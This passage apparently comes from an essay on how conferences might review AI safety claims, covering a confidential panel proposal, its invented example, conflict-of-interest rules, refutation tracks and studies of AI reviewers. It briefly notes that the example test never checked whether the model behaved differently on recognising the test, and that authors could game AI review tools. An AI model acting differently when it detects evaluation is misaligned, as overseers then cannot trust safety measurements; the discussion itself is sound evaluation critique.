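- On 2,400 private prompts, the model does not exceed the threshold. The panel sees the prompts, the scoring rules and the reasons for the threshold.
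- On a public set of harmful requests, training raised the refusal rate from 71% to 94%, a gain of 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.4 to 26.7). Anyone can rerun this test. The example actually says that training "reduces" the refusal rate, which must be a slip.
- Ninety days of monitoring showed no worsening pattern of incidents. The evidence stays secret, so the authors can mention this only as background.

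The panel finds the claim about the threshold "adequately supported within the stated scope", with three caveats. The judge disagreed with people on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts, and this was not taken into account when the result was compared with the threshold. The model was tested without tools or an agent harness. There was also no check on whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

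Each of these caveats could change the conclusion. An 8% error rate on 2,400 prompts means about 190 misjudged answers. If most of those were harmful answers that the judge passed, the true rate of harmful answers would be several points higher than reported. Failure on simple prompts without a harness is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A strict panel would have required more tests before accepting the words "below the threshold".

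The panel also misses a mismatch between the test and the title. According to the scope statement, the authors relaxed the model's refusals and switched off its other safeguards for the private test. This is a sensible way to measure what the model can do, but it can't show that refusal training keeps the danger low. The public test measures refusals, but a higher refusal rate doesn't show how much help an attacker could still get.

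The example is only an illustration, and its caveats would be very useful to a careful reader. But most people would see the label "Confidentially Reviewed" and the word "adequately". METR's separate grades for evidence, reasoning and agreement would convey the panel's view better than a single verdict.

### Whether it would work

Material under confidential review could leak. The researchers reply that medical ethics boards and government bodies already review sensitive material, and propose access logs, secure systems and a ban on copies. This is a reasonable answer for a pilot of five papers. The most dangerous material could also stay in the restricted category, though the claim it supports would then be weaker.

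Capture is harder to prevent because many qualified reviewers have ties to the developers. Panel members would have to step aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years, received funding from the developer in the past two, or had substantial shares in it or close family working there. These rules are stricter than the AEF-1 checklist, but the detailed list omits job offers, which have already been an issue at METR. Hosts could also have conflicts, since a government institute that tested a model before its release might later host the review of a paper that relies on its findings.

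The panel would also have very little time for a dangerous-capability test, with 40 to 60 hours shared among five to seven people. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, a larger task than checking one paper, took roughly 1,100 hours. Reading the 2,400 prompts and answers in the invented example at one minute each would take 40 hours, so the panel would have to rely on samples, and its statement should give their size.

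Developers could avoid the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a company website cannot. They add that a developer's unwillingness to show its evidence even in confidence is informative. The first point applies to research methods but much less to release decisions. Developers justify those in system cards and risk reports, which regulators and customers read without waiting for a conference. The second point holds only if people notice that a paper is missing, and they can't tell whether a company withheld a paper or never wrote one.

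The rules on coverage also let some papers avoid the requirements. DeepSeek's R1 would probably fall below the computing threshold. Its base model has 37 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses for each token) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. R1's later training used far less computing and would not change this much. Publishing tests of the listed dangerous abilities would have brought the paper under the rules automatically, but DeepSeek published none. Reviewers would have to decide whether its safety report counts as a justification for release. A small developer that tests for dangerous abilities would therefore face more scrutiny than one that doesn't.

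Conference review is also slower than model releases. Authors usually submit to NeurIPS in May and get a decision in September. GPT-6 Astra's successor came out about eleven weeks after it, so a review that began with the first release would have ended after the second. The researchers criticise outside audits for taking weeks to months, but their own process would rarely be faster, and they don't list this among the objections they answer.

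They do answer the related objection that a model may behave differently in use than it did in the test. They say scope statements would not remove that uncertainty but would make it traceable. They are right, and scope statements also help with the delay. If a paper identifies the exact version and safeguards it tested, readers can work out whether the result still applies to a newer model.

The strongest argument for the proposal is that better evidence in conference papers would improve the tools used in release decisions, because developers' system cards cite conference research and use tests that came out of it. The checklist questions would achieve much of this improvement with few extra resources. For example, the question on uncertainty would have prompted DeepSeek to add confidence intervals to its safety results, which have none. The panel would need more resources and cover at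 most five papers per cycle, so NeurIPS could sensibly adopt the questions first and decide on the panel later.

The proposal was written with the NeurIPS position paper track in mind. In 2026 that track widened its scope to include more technically grounded arguments. The change gives such proposals a better chance of being considered, but it adds no requirements for authors who make safety claims.

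### Correction after publication

Reviewers will miss errors under any system, so conferences also need a way to correct them. A researcher who finds a serious mistake in a conference paper has few prominent places to publish the correction. DeepSeek's paper, for instance, was on the cover of *Nature*, but the critique of it appeared in a far less prominent journal. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed that machine learning conferences create a "refutations and critiques" track for papers that challenge published work. NeurIPS selected their paper for a talk in its position-paper track.

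The work of Chouldechova and colleagues on attack success rates is an example of what such a track could publish. They were able to recheck an earlier comparison of attacks because the model was open and the method was public, which they could not have done with a private test on a private model.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that better disclosure beforehand would leave fewer papers in need of refutation. It could also produce more refutations at first, because critics would have something to check. Both proposals are needed either way, because a correction arrives after people have acted on the claim but can draw on everyone who reads the paper, rather than only a few reviewers working to a deadline.

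### AI reviewers

Conferences receive far more papers than expert reviewers can read carefully, and some now use AI to help review them. AAAI, a large AI conference, used it to review all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting. AI reviewers could also help check safety claims, since they can read the code and supplementary files that human reviewers often skip for lack of time.

Kim and colleagues tested the quality of criticisms by human and AI reviewers. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with the original reviewers' reports, and had three AI models review the same early drafts. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews, judging whether each was correct, then whether it mattered, and finally whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

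OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combines all three, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored about the same as that reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of their criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had.

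The researchers told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. This favours the AI reviewers when comparing the share of important criticisms, because a person who also lists minor corrections will have a lower share even if the review is just as useful. All 82 papers were eventually published, so the study can't show whether AI would catch a paper that should be rejected. It also covers the physical, biological and health sciences, not AI safety.

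AI reviewers also tend to notice the same things. Pairs of them overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of people, so adding AI reviewers brings less variety than adding people. Most of the AI reviewers' mistakes came from not knowing the customs of a specialised field, losing track of details across long documents, or exaggerating minor problems. The DeepSeek supplement would test how well they keep track of details. To notice that its praise for R1 holds only with the filter, a reviewer has to compare a sentence with a table on the previous page of an 83-page document.

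Wilder argues in *What's next for machine learning peer review?* that current models judge the soundness of a paper better than the average machine learning review does, because they are better at catching errors in proofs, code and experimental practice. He also wants this tested properly before conferences rely on it. The results of Kim and colleagues are broadly consistent with his view, and newer models may well do better than the ones they tested.

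But finding errors is only part of reviewing. *TASTE*, an August 2026 study by Baig, Joren and Benton, asked models to choose between two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs labelled by experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model runs from about 50% to 69%, so it may have done no better than guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

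The experts' labels are opinions, and people agree with them only about three-quarters of the time. But the newer models' poor scores suggest that general progress in AI has not yet improved their judgement about safety research. Judging a safety claim is also different from judging a research proposal, and is closer to the error-finding that AI does well. A sensible division of work would have AI check whether the numbers, code and text agree, while people decide whether the evidence is strong enough for the conclusion.

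Even this limited use would change how people write. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) points out that any automated signal directs reviewers' attention and gives authors an incentive to satisfy it, even when a person makes the final decision. It asks the makers of AI review tools to state how they assume those signals relate to scientific quality. For safety claims, a tool that rewards complete scope statements might lead developers to write many such statements about weak tests. Developers could also run the same tool on their drafts until it flagged no problems, so a clean AI review would become less informative each year unless the conference kept checking the tool against human experts.
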